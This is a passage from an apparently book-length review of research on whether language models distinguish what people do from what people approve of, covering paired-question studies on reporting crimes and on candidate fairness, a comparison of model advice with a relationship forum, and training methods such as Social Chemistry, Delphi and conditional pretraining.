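The game experiments asked models only about conduct, and the appropriateness ratings asked only about approval. Researchers can test whether a model distinguishes the two by describing a single situation and asking both what people do in it and what they should do. A model that did not distinguish what is common from what is approved would tend to give the same answer to both questions. Two studies from 2026 use such paired questions, one about reporting crimes and one about choosing between candidates. A third compares models' free-form advice with the advice that members of an online forum voted for.

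### Reporting a stranger, a friend or a relative

In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, each prompt describes somebody who witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The crime is an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity. The frauds range from padding a travel expense by $20 to padding a department's travel budget by $20,000 with fabricated slips. Each of the 16 combinations of severity and closeness has 27 versions, and each version appears with three questions, which makes 1,296 prompts.

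The researchers gave the prompts to six post-trained models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Each model had to answer yes or no and give a reason. The reporting ratio is the share of answers in favour of reporting.

| Question | What the researchers use it to measure | Reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report? | Injunctive norm | Median above 0.9 in every model |
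| Do people report? | Descriptive norm | About 0.5 on average, varying widely between situations |
| Do you report? | The model's own decision | Above 0.9 on average |

Models favoured reporting more often when the crime was worse and less often when the offender had a closer relationship with the witness. Closeness made little difference to their answers about what is right but a large difference to their predictions of what people do. When a best friend had broken into a house and stolen the valuables, o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right but that people don't do it.

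Reporting a friend is a good test case because it may well be both rare and approved of. The gap between the two sets of answers is evidence that these models do not simply infer approval from frequency. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because a yes-or-no answer may give only the model's best guess. If a model estimated that 55% of people would report an acquaintance and 45% would report a friend, its reporting ratio could fall from 1 to 0. A rightness ratio close to 1 may likewise conceal uncertainty about whether turning in a brother is right.

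The models' own decisions were much closer to what they called right than to what they predicted people would do. It is consistent to believe that most people would protect a brother and to decide not to do so oneself, although the researchers describe this as an inconsistency. Nobody asked people what they themselves would do in these scenarios, so it is unknown whether their answers would show the same pattern.

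Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. The witness is "someone" and the offender is that person's friend or relative, so a model could answer "Do you report it?" as an outsider with no tie to the offender. Closeness would then have little reason to affect the answer. Whoever "you" refers to, the answer is only a stated intention, because no model in the whistleblower study had a chance to report anyone. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) also concludes that language models' descriptions of themselves are generic. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave no usable answer to "Do you report it?" about 18% of the time, far more often than the other models.

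The researchers also counted moral words in the models' reasons. Loyalty words were more common when models predicted what people do, and care words tended to be more common when models said what people should do. The word list includes "family", "kin" and "companion" as loyalty words, so just mentioning the relationship raises a reason's loyalty score. However, the researchers found similar patterns with a trained classifier that does not rely on counting words.

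### The missing human answers

The study has very little human data to show whether the models' predictions of conduct are accurate. In a pilot, four annotators judged whether 80 of the scenarios *should* be reported, and all four agreed on 61% of them. The models' answers had an average correlation of 0.88 with the annotators' and an average error of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the annotators judged what ought to happen, even perfect agreement would not show that the models accurately predict what people do, although the researchers present the pilot as a check on those predictions. In their discussion of limitations, they acknowledge that they cannot assess how well the predictions match real behaviour.

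Other research supports the general direction of the predictions. McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) cite a finding that adults are less willing to report a brother than a stranger for a hypothetical crime. Across ten studies in *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019), 2,847 participants consistently expected to protect people close to them, particularly after very serious thefts or sexual harassment. The models' rising reporting ratios for worse crimes don't necessarily conflict with this, because people may report serious crimes more often overall while the difference between how they treat a friend and a stranger grows. The whistleblower study does not report testing whether the models predict that growing difference.

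These human results are also predictions. As Warren points out in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, Weidman and colleagues' participants only said how they would respond, and may have underestimated their willingness to lie to the police for someone they love. A model could therefore match the psychological literature and still be wrong about what witnesses do. *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (Soter, Berg and colleagues, 2021) examines the contrast between "would" and "should" in people, and could be a starting point for collecting human answers to both questions.

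### Two candidates with the same record

Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, use paired questions to study decisions about people. Each of their 697 scenarios presents two candidates who have the same qualifications but different demographic descriptions. In one, a pharmacy chain is choosing between a White woman aged 18 to 30 and a Black woman aged 30 to 60, who both have the same degree, experience and licence. The other scenarios concern housing, education, criminal sentences, customer service and the moderation of online posts.

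Under the descriptive prompt, the model predicts what is most likely to happen in the real world, such as which candidate an employer will pick for an interview. Under the normative prompt, the model is the final decision-maker and decides what should happen. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified each answer as treating the candidates equally, favouring the one from the historically privileged group, or favouring the one from a marginalised group. A human annotator agreed with 98.8% of 720 sampled classifications.

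Bhargava and colleagues calculate three measures from the equal answers:

- The Normative Engagement Rate (NER) is the share of normative prompts that receive an equal answer.
- The Normative Leakage Rate (NLR) is the share of descriptive prompts that receive an equal answer.
- Normative–Descriptive Separation (NDS) is the difference between them, NER − NLR.

In the sentencing scenarios, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 always recommended equal sentences (NER = 1.00) but predicted them only 5% of the time (NLR = 0.05), for a separation of +0.95. GPT-5.5 both recommended and predicted equal sentences every time, so its separation was 0. Across the six kinds of decision, the average separation was +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, +0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −0.14 for GPT-5.5.

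A high separation shows that a model answers the two questions differently, but not that either answer is correct. In one sentencing scenario, two defendants with clean records have pleaded guilty to loitering, and the probation department has recommended the same fine and community service for both. The same sentence for both is surely the most likely outcome, yet predicting it increases a model's "leakage". Equal predictions can be right even where discrimination is real. Suppose a shop refunds 95% of its upper-class customers and 85% of its working-class ones. A refund is the most likely outcome for a customer of either class, so a perfectly informed model would predict a refund for both and score badly.

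The measure also doesn't account for which candidate the model predicts will do better. In the education scenarios, when Claude Opus 4.6 predicted unequal outcomes, it mostly predicted that the candidate from the marginalised group would do better. Those predictions raise its separation as much as predictions of discrimination against that candidate would.

GPT-5.5 may therefore have scored low because it learned little about discrimination, or because it learned about discrimination but declines to predict it for two particular people. Asking it for the callback rates that field experiments have found would help show which explanation is right.

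An average can also hide how often a model's answer changes with the question. Qwen3-32B had a separation of only +0.06 over all 697 scenarios, but it predicted unequal outcomes and recommended equal ones in 21% of them and did the reverse in 15%.

### Forced choices, list order and single words

Some of GPT-5.5's negative separation comes from an instruction that only the normative prompts contained. In 255 scenarios, including all those about hiring and housing, the normative prompt ended by telling the model that it must select one candidate, so an equal answer meant disobeying. GPT-5.5 predicted equal outcomes in all 150 hiring scenarios, but when told to select one candidate, it did so in 66 of them. Its separation in hiring was therefore 0.56 − 1.00 = −0.44. This figure could come from a model that discriminates only when it makes the decision, or from one that simply follows instructions.

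Bhargava and colleagues reran these prompts without the instruction. They also tested a simplified template on 20 scenarios for each kind of decision, with and without the word "likely" in the descriptive question. The table gives the average separation in each case.

| Model | Main test | Without the forced choice | Simplified template | Simplified template without "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
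| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.55 | +0.72 | +0.82 | +0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.52 | +0.76 | +0.83 | +0.55 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | +0.43 | +0.67 | +0.51 | +0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.42 | +0.57 | +0.80 | +0.76 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.00 |

Removing "likely" changed the models' averages by up to 0.46 (for GPT-OSS 120B, before rounding) and moved Mistral Large 3 from third place to first. Without "likely", the question is what each candidate "gets" in the real world, which a model can more easily take as a request for a decision. Removing "should" from the normative question changed every model's average by less than 0.03, probably because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision-maker. The choice of template matters as much as single words do. Qwen3-32B's answers to the two questions hardly differ in the main test but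 differ clearly in the simplified one, although the smaller set of scenarios may explain part of that change.

The order of the candidates had a large effect on forced choices. The main test always listed the candidate from the privileged group first. On a scale from −1 to +1, where positive scores mean a preference for that candidate, Claude Sonnet 4.6's unequal decisions in hiring scored +0.68. With the order reversed, they scored −0.91. Half the sum of the two scores, about −0.11, estimates the effect of the candidates' groups, and half the difference, about +0.80, estimates the effect of being listed first. The apparent preference for privileged candidates was therefore almost entirely a preference for whoever was listed first. All six models showed this preference for the first candidate in forced choices. Averaged over both orders, all six models' hiring choices leaned towards the candidate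 from the marginalised group.

These problems affect the direction of the choices more than the ranking of the models. Reversing the order moved the average separations by at most 0.15 and did not change the ranking of the six models. The two Claude models separated the questions clearly under every wording in the table, while GPT-5.5 never did. Bhargava and colleagues recommend using the scores only to compare models under the same template, and the spread in the table supports that advice.

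The researchers chose equal treatment as their standard and did not ask people which outcome they would approve of. They acknowledge that some theories of justice would favour the candidate from the marginalised group when the qualifications are equal. The benchmark therefore uses "normative" to mean fair by a stated standard. Its normative prompt also requires the model to make the decision, so it is closer to "Do you report?" than to "Is it right to report?". A model could recommend equal treatment in every scenario even if it could not accurately estimate how many people would approve.

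### Advice about leaving

Outside experiments, people usually describe a problem and ask for advice without saying whether they want to know what others do or what they should do. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, van Nuenen (2026) examined how models respond to such requests. He took 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where members vote on each other's comments, and gave the text of each post to four models with no further instructions. He then compared their replies with the highest-voted substantial comment on the same post. Votes roughly measure which advice the voters approve of.

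His main measure is the leave ratio. It is the number of expressions such as "leave", "divorce" and "walk away" in a reply, divided by that number plus the number of expressions such as "communicate", "forgive" and "work through". He calculated a similar ratio for words of obligation, such as "should" and "must", compared with words of possibility, such as "might" and "could".

| Measure | Top comments | DeepSeek v3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-4.1-nano | Ministral 8B |
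|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of obligation, all posts | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Leave ratio, 153 posts with strong consensus | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The last row covers posts, many of them about controlling behaviour or infidelity, where at least 70% of the qualifying comments contained mostly leave-oriented language. On one post about a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships, the top comment called his behaviour abuse and told her to leave. A model suggested an open conversation about how his behaviour made her feel.

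The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did. In a separate task, the models sorted the posts into 70 categories, and for 891 posts all four chose a category that implied harm. Even on those posts, their leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum. These results are the evidence for van Nuenen's claim that models recognise harm without authorising people to act on it.

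There is weaker support for a second claim, that the models apply a ceiling to their advice however clear the situation is. The four models' average leave ratio rose from 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on posts with strong consensus, and was about half of the forum's ratio both times. The difference from the forum grew from 0.28 to 0.41, but partly because van Nuenen selected posts where human commenters wrote about leaving, which guarantees a high ratio for the humans but not for the models. The models' ratio was also lower, at 0.28, on posts where none of them had identified harm, so their advice did vary with whether they had identified harm.

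Counting words is an imperfect way to measure what a reply recommends. A long reply that lists several options will contain words of both kinds, and "communicate that you are leaving" counts once for each side. As a check, two people compared 50 pairs of replies. Both saw a difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving in 20 of the pairs, and in all 20 they agreed on which reply favoured it more. Their agreement supports the direction of the result more than its exact size.

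The forum is not a neutral standard either. Its voters reward blunt, confident comments about one-sided accounts, and nobody knows whether the advice turned out well. Van Nuenen says he chose the forum because its norms are unusually strong, and he does not present it as a model of good advice. The four systems were also small or inexpensive, and larger models might behave differently.

### More prescriptive or less

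This finding seems to contradict the idea that post-training makes models more prescriptive. Shapira and colleagues concluded from the game experiments that post-training moves models' predictions from what people do towards what people approve of. The whistleblower researchers likewise suggest that it may contribute to a bias towards "should" answers. Van Nuenen, however, considers post-training a plausible reason why models tell people what to do less often than the forum does.

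Both could be true, because an answer can be prescriptive in content, if it reflects what people approve of rather than what they usually do, or in manner, if it tells somebody to act. A counsellor who declines to say whether a client should divorce is hardly prescriptive in manner, but she may be following her profession's norm about how to advise. OpenAI has adopted a similar norm for ChatGPT. In a post about changes to the assistant, it wrote that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, but should help the person weigh the pros and cons. OpenAI may not have trained GPT-4.1-nano to follow this policy, and van Nuenen tested that model outside ChatGPT.

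This explanation of the forum result can fit almost any answer, because a firm answer can be taken as evidence that a model follows approved norms about crime, and an evasive one as evidence that it follows approved norms about advice. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure beforehand which kind of reply people approve of in each setting. The votes in Van Nuenen's study come closest to this, and by that measure the models fell short of what this community approves of.

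The answer format may also explain some of the difference. The whistleblower study allowed only yes or no, and many of the hiring and housing prompts required a choice, while the models could respond to the forum posts at any length. A model that answers "yes" to reporting a brother might suggest talking to him first if it could answer freely. Asking the models a yes-or-no question about each forum post, and letting them answer the crime scenarios at length, would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

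In one further test, Van Nuenen told the models to respond to 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, which is closer to asking what people there do than to asking for advice. The gap between the models and the forum shrank by 38% for recommendations to leave and by 48% for hedging, and DeepSeek in particular imitated the forum's style convincingly. The models had therefore learned more about the forum's norms than their ordinary advice showed. But their replies also contained more sympathy and less explicit permission to act than before, which widened the gap in that respect by 77%.

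### Better pairs, and the missing base models

A model that answers differently when asked what people do and what they should do can distinguish the two in that situation. When it then has to decide or give advice without being told which norm to use, its response shows which answer its default resembles. In the whistleblower study, the default resembled the answer about what is right. Neither finding shows that the model's beliefs about people are accurate or that it would later act in line with its answers.

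The questions would be more informative if they could be checked against people's answers, which is difficult with a question as ambiguous as "Is it right to report?". *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of economic games, avoids the ambiguity by telling participants that "socially appropriate" means what most people agree is correct or ethical. Borah and colleagues asked their participants what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. Strimling and colleagues could go further and check each model's estimate against a real average rating.

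A similar pair for whistleblowing would be "Out of 100 people who saw this, how many would report it?" and "Out of 100 people, how many would approve of reporting it?". Researchers could in principle answer the first by observing behaviour, and could answer the second with an opinion poll. Percentages would also show differences of degree that yes-or-no answers hide. Researchers could then ask, as a separate third question, whether reporting is right.

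Better wording would still not show whether a model learned the distinction in pretraining or post-training, because all the models in these three studies had been through both. Their base models might already answer the two questions differently, since the pretraining text presumably contains plenty of stories about people who protect their friends and plenty of advice against it.

The whistleblower study compared different kinds of post-training, using two sizes of the OLMo model, each in one version tuned to follow instructions and one tuned to reason before answering. The four models differed greatly. One favoured reporting in 58% of its answers about what is right and 75% of its predictions, the reverse of the usual order. Another favoured it in 84% of its answers about what is right, 11% of its predictions and 53% of its own decisions. Since the two versions of each size come from the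 same base model, some of these differences must have arisen in post-training. The researchers left out the base models, which do not follow instructions consistently, so the comparison does not show what the answers were like before post-training.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), base models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families predicted people's choices in psychological experiments better than their post-trained counterparts did, whatever the method of post-training. The base versions might therefore also have given better answers to "Do people report?", but this result concerns only what people do, not what they should do.

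Researchers could test both halves without relying on instructions by having base and post-trained models complete sentences such as "Out of 100 people who saw this, the number who reported it was". Suppose a base model estimated that 50 people reported it and 80 approved of reporting it, while its post-trained version estimated 40 and 90. The gap would have grown from 30 to 50, so pretraining would account for more than half of the final gap. If a count of real witnesses and a poll gave 50 and 80, post-training would have made the model worse at estimating both norms, even though its answers separated them more clearly.

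## Adding labels of approval to the training data

Most of the evidence so far about approval comes from finished assistants, so it is hard to say where they learned what people approve of. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding judgments of approval to the training data and measuring what changes. Some have trained models on large collections of judgments about everyday conduct after pretraining, while others have marked each sentence of the pretraining text as good or bad.

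### Rules of thumb

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 judgments of everyday conduct. They are based on 104,000 one-sentence situations from an advice column, a set of very short stories and two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they behaved badly. Paid online workers read each situation and wrote one to five rules of thumb that it brought to mind, as if explaining acceptable conduct to a five-year-old. Each rule pairs an action with a judgment of it, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am".

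One situation can bring several rules to mind. For "punching a friend who stole from me", these include that injuring people is unacceptable, that people should not steal and that it is OK to want revenge. Confessions and stories often leave such rules unstated, so the dataset writes them out for models that would otherwise have to infer them.

Workers also labelled the rules and the actions in them. Four of the labels concern norms:

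| Label | What the worker estimates | Closest term here |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgment | How good or bad the action is | The worker's own moral view |
| Expected agreement | What share of people would agree with the judgment | A belief about the injunctive norm |
| Cultural pressure | How strongly people feel pushed to do the action or avoid it | A belief about likely sanctions |
| Legality | Whether the action is legal | The law |

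Forbes and colleagues call cultural pressure a descriptive norm and legality a prescriptive one. Under the definitions used here, none of the four labels is descriptive, because none records how often people perform the action being labeled. A model trained on them gets a lot of evidence about approval but almost none about frequency.

The labels were worth keeping separate because they do not always match. When workers expected nearly everyone to share a judgment, the cultural pressure they reported closely matched it, but the pressure varied much more when they expected disagreement. They called some actions bad but considered them a matter of individual discretion, and called others morally neutral but saw strong pressure for or against them.

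The expected-agreement label usually records one worker's guess about what everyone else thinks, rather than the result of a poll, because there are 365,000 sets of labels for the 292,000 rules, or about 1.25 per rule. If workers share a mistaken belief about what others approve of, as the landlords in the earlier example did, the labels will contain the same mistake.

Forbes and colleagues then trained several language models on the dataset. They gave each label value its own token and put these tokens in the same string as the text, so the models learned labels and rules together by ordinary next-token prediction. People rated how relevant the models' rules were to new situations, from 1 to 3. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, scored 2.53. The same network trained on the dataset without pretraining scored 1.37, barely more than the 1.25 for rules picked at random. Pretraining evidently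 supplied most of what the model needed to recognise which rules apply. The dataset taught it to state them, since GPT-2 XL without this extra training produced nothing resembling a rule.

The models were worse at following the labels. When the researchers asked GPT-2 XL for an action with particular labels, its accuracy was 0.51 for moral judgment (compared with 0.27 for random actions), 0.42 for cultural pressure (0.21) and 0.38 for expected agreement (0.28). The model therefore learned least about how many people share a judgment, which is the label closest to an injunctive norm. This may be partly because one worker's guess is noisy.

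### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used these judgments to build Delphi, a system that replies to a short description of conduct with a verdict such as "it's rude". They started from UNICORN, an 11-billion-parameter version of the pretrained model T5 that had been further trained on common-sense questions, and trained it on 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million of these came from Social Chemistry, whose rules a program had turned into questions and answers, partly by reversing them. For example, the program turned the rule that it is kind to protect other people's feelings into the statement that it is rude to do so, and gave "no, it is kind" as the right answer.

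Converting the data into Delphi's training examples removed most of the separate labels. The examples contain the action, often some context, and the judgment, but not the labels for expected agreement or cultural pressure. Delphi therefore learned to give the judgment a worker would give, without learning how many people would share it.

The later journal version, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, compares Delphi with general-purpose models on judgments that Delphi had not seen:

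| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, no examples in the prompt | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |
| Delphi | 92.8% |

The text describes Delphi's 92.8% as agreement with the workers' labels, but according to the methods section, three new crowdworkers voted on whether each of 1,000 written answers was plausible, which is a more lenient test.

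The results only partly support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. Adding examples to the prompt, which does not change the model, closed more than two-thirds of the gap between GPT-3 and Delphi. GPT-4 closed almost 60% of that gap without examples, and the paper gives no figure for GPT-4 with examples. Delphi also had an advantage over GPT-4 because it had learned the conventions of the dataset that supplied the test questions.

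Delphi did well with few labels. On an automatic measure, it scored 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the examples (at most about 1,700 judgments) and 93.2% after training on all the examples. This suggests that a small number of labels mostly showed the model how to use what it already knew, and that the rest refined the result.

The comparison is out of date, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and far stronger models have replaced it. Strimling and colleagues used a different test, appropriateness ratings, so their results aren't directly comparable. But GPT-4.5 came closer to the American average on that test than any participant did, without training on that dataset. A current model seems unlikely to need 1.7 million extra judgments to predict ordinary American approval.

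Delphi handled context better than GPT-3. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On 259 situations with added details, it was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3. But it had trouble with some questions that most people would find easy, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

One test resembles the paired questions in the previous section. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", it disagreed with only 0.2%, or about 16. They interpret this as a difference between the world as it is and as people want it to be. The model may have learned that difference,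 even though its training data were nearly all about approval. However, the test is weak evidence of how well Delphi separates the two kinds of norm, because "have the right" can refer to law, practice or morality, and Delphi agreed with almost everything under both wordings.

### Predictions in the form of verdicts

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole task, using the first version of Delphi as their main example. They accept that a model trained on pairs of situations and judgments could, at best, reproduce the results of polling the same people at the same time. Such a model would be a tool for describing opinion, and its builders should compare it with surveys and other established methods. But Delphi gives answers like "it's wrong", which state what one ought to do rather than describe what people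 think. Talat and colleagues argue that a system that gives such answers creates and reinforces norms, whatever its builders intended.

If 60% of workers would call an act wrong and 40% would call it okay, a survey would show both figures, but a model that always outputs its most probable answer will label the act wrong every time.

Talat and colleagues call this problem the tyranny of the mean. When a crowd guessed the weight of an ox, the average was close to the truth, which could be checked by weighing the ox. Moral questions have no such measurement, and majorities have held views that later generations rejected, including support for slavery. Hostility to Roma people is still the majority view in parts of Europe, so a model trained on judgments from those places could learn to approve of discrimination. People change such views by arguing about them, but nobody can argue with a verdict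 given without reasons or hold a particular person responsible for it.

They also question whether all the labels are moral judgments. A single scale of approval hides whether a judgment concerns morality, religion or health. Delphi labeled drinking soy milk as bad for someone allergic to soy, which is a matter of health. It gave the answer "You shouldn't" both for Mormons drinking coffee, which concerns a religious rule, and for pregnant women doing so, which concerns a medical risk.

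In reply to such concerns, Jiang and colleagues write that they designed Delphi to predict people's judgments, not to prescribe a "moral truth". They released the judgments without endorsing them, and they say Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also argue that learning from many people's views leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from principles would.

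This is a better description of the system's purpose than of how it appeared to the public. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the public demonstration was first described as a "moral machine", and a disclaimer and conditions of use were added after people had circulated its worst answers. The two papers also word the main result differently. The earlier one says Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, while the later one says it matches workers' labels.

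The researchers also go beyond prediction when they correct Delphi. In the test on human rights, they counted every disagreement as bias, regardless of how the workers would have answered. This standard is reasonable, but it is their own moral claim. They defend combining popular judgments with general principles by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who held that each should correct the other. One of their later versions, which adds ten moral rules to Delphi's predictions, was 3.7 percentage points more accurate on difficult questions from the public and 2.0 points less accurate on the original dataset.

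The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Talat and colleagues show that a common judgment does not settle a moral question and that "it's wrong" leaves out whose judgment it is. They do not show that such judgments are unpredictable. Jiang and colleagues show that labels help a model predict one group's judgments, but Delphi's answers are still worded as verdicts, even if they were intended as descriptions. An answer such as "about six in ten American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would address much of Talat and colleagues' objection. To produce it, Delphi would have needed a measure of agreement, preferably from a real poll.

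### Marking text during pretraining

Delphi learned from the labels only after ordinary pretraining had taught its base model to imitate text of every kind. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to supply signals of approval from the start of pretraining. They wanted a model to learn from objectionable text without imitating it. Deleting such text would also discard useful information, and a model trained without insults may be worse at dealing with them.

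Their most successful method is conditional training. A scoring program gives each sentence (or line of computer code) xᵢ a score R(xᵢ), which is higher when the sentence is more acceptable. The researchers then put a marker cᵢ in front of it, meaning "good" if R(xᵢ) is at least a chosen threshold t, and "bad" otherwise. The model learns to predict the marked text, so training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

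log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

This is the usual pretraining objective applied to slightly different text. To generate something, the researchers start the model with the "good" marker.

Suppose that 30% of the replies to a certain kind of forum post are insults. A standard model learns to insult with a probability of 0.3. Suppose also that the scorer marks nine-tenths of the insults as bad and everything else as good, so 27% of replies are "bad" and 73% are "good". The conditional model learns that a reply after "bad" is always an insult, and that a reply after "good" is an insult with a probability of 0.03 / 0.73, or about 0.04. If it also chooses the markers in their usual proportions, its overall probability of insulting is still 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0.04, or about 0.3. The model therefore still learns how often people write insults, but it writes few of them when it is given the "good"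 marker by default.

Korbak and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with its own scorer:

| Task | What lowers the score | Where the standard comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding offensive text | A high estimated probability that the sentence is rude or disrespectful | A classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments |
| Avoiding personal information | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details | A detection program |
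| Writing tidy Python code | Breaches of PEP 8, a style guide | The authors of the guide |

The models had 124 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Delphi, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. After training, each model generated 4,096 short samples. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, a reduction of about 92%. The score was still falling when training ended.

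Conditional training did little harm to the models' ability on the language tasks. The models did slightly better than standard ones at predicting the last word of a passage and about as well on a set of language-understanding tests. They did worse at programming, where filtering (training only on documents with good scores) worked better. Filtering also produced the tidiest code. But on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how much the model's text differed from a much stronger model's. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that this measure is a little unfair to conditional training, because the stronger model's text contains no markers.

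The same scorers produced the labels and graded the results, so the evaluation could not reveal their mistakes. In the invented forum, the insults that remain after the "good" marker are exactly the ones the scorer missed. It would have missed them again when grading, and the results would have shown complete success. Human ratings of the samples would have been a better check, especially since the "human preferences" in the paper's title reached the models only through the scorers.

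### Early or late

Korbak and colleagues also compared conditional training from the start with standard pretraining followed by conditional training on the last half or the last tenth of the data. Conditional training from the start gave the best scores. On the personal information task, for example, the models produced 0.0013 detected items per character when all the training text had markers, 0.0018 when half of it did, and 0.0023 when, apparently, only a tenth did. They conclude that learning desirable behaviour from the outset is better than learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it.

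But the models that received labels earlier also received more of them, so the results can't show whether a label has more effect near the beginning of training than near the end. Testing that would require labeling the same amount of text at both stages. The comparison also leaves out reward-based post-training, now a common method, because the researchers' own attempts at it did not give competitive results. It may therefore be weak evidence of how current assistants would compare.

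The difference was large when another model searched for prompts that would provoke bad output. On personal information, the early-trained model took ten rounds of searching to reach the score that the late-trained model reached after one. No method was safe, since the scores were still rising after ten rounds. A "good" marker makes disapproved text less likely, but the model can still write it.

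Larger developers took up the idea quickly. Korbak and colleagues cite the technical report on PaLM 2, a 2023 model that had good results on toxicity after Google added markers to only a fraction of its pretraining text, so marking all the text may be unnecessary. The experiments by Korbak and colleagues are too small to show how much the markers would improve a current model that also goes through extensive post-training.

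### Norms without labels of approval

The toxicity scorer applied one standard to all of the text, although a remark that is offensive in one forum may be a friendly joke in another. Hebert, Kopp and Cohen (2026), in *Community Norms in the Spotlight*, propose that models learn the norms of each community during pretraining. They report only one preliminary experiment, and their proposal concerns models that classify online discussions, for instance to detect hate speech, rather than general-purpose assistants.

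Such a model would be trained on unlabelled discussions to predict whether one comment replies to another, reconstruct a hidden comment from those around it, and identify whether two branches belong to the same discussion. It would also learn similar internal representations for discussions from the same community and different ones for discussions from different communities.

Hebert and colleagues tried only the last of these tasks, with Reddit communities they had grouped by politics, age and gender. In a plot of the model's representations, the political and age groups formed separate clusters. Training directly rewarded this separation, so the clusters are weak evidence that the model learned norms. Older and younger people also discuss different subjects, so vocabulary alone might be enough to tell them apart.

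The tasks would mostly teach descriptive norms of writing. Hebert and colleagues hope that reconstructing a hidden comment will show the model what kind of reply is appropriate, but the model can directly learn only what kind of reply people posted. As with meals on the bus, that does not show whether the other members approve. Votes and moderators' decisions would be better evidence of approval. The researchers used votes only to select popular discussions for the experiment.

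Moderation is also a practical problem for any method that learns from disapproved text, because platforms remove much of what a model would need to see with a "bad" marker. Hebert and colleagues found that only 183 of the 1,394 discussions in a dataset of online abuse from 2021 were still available in late 2025.

### Knowing what people approve of and acting on it

Social Chemistry's labels describe conduct, and a model trained on them learns to say what people think of an action. Markers in the pretraining text describe the writing itself, and they change what the model writes. The two kinds of label can conflict. A toxicity scorer would probably mark "Only a pig would eat on the bus" as bad because it is rude, even though it expresses an injunctive norm, and would probably accept a polite guide to cheating on expenses. A model that learned only from these markers might become more courteous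 without learning anything new about whether cheating on expenses is acceptable.

| Training signal | Whose approval it records | What it mainly teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry's labels | Crowdworkers judging by North American norms | Knowledge of approval, including guesses about agreement |
| Delphi's judgments | Mostly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States | Knowledge of approval, in the form of verdicts |
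| Toxicity markers | Raters of online comments, through a classifier | A default for how to write |
| Style markers for Python | The authors of a style guide | A default for how to write code |
| Community membership (proposed) | Nobody's directly | What people in each community usually write |

A model's knowledge of what people approve of can affect what a system writes by default if another program acts on that knowledge. Jiang and colleagues had a small language model propose several ways to continue a story, then used Delphi to choose the one it judged most favourably. Human readers rated the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher than the strongest alternatives on measures such as care and fairness, with no loss in writing quality. The story generator had received no labels of approval, so the stories improved only because Delphi selected among its continuations.

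The reverse is also possible, because conditional training gives a model probabilities that contain an estimate of the scorer's label, even if the model could not answer the question "Is this reply rude?" in words. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a reply would carry a "bad" marker is p(bad) × p(reply | bad) / p(reply). For an insult in the invented forum, this is 0.27 × 1 / 0.3, or 0.9, the share of insults that the scorer catches. Korbak and colleagues did not test this estimate, but they could compare it with both the scorer's labels and people's ratings.

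The markers could also show whose approval they represent, with a separate "good" and "bad" for each community based on its own members' ratings. A model trained this way might learn that the same joke is welcome in one forum and offensive in another. Its developers would still have to choose which community's marker to use by default.

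## Learning norms from sanctions

Labels show a model directly what people approve of, but people rarely provide them in daily life. A newcomer to a workplace or forum usually learns a rule when someone breaks it and others react. These reactions add information that counts of behavior lack, since two groups may behave the same way even though only one would object to someone acting differently. A 2026 experiment tested whether language models can learn rules this way. The models often learned the rule, but they also copied habits that nobody required.

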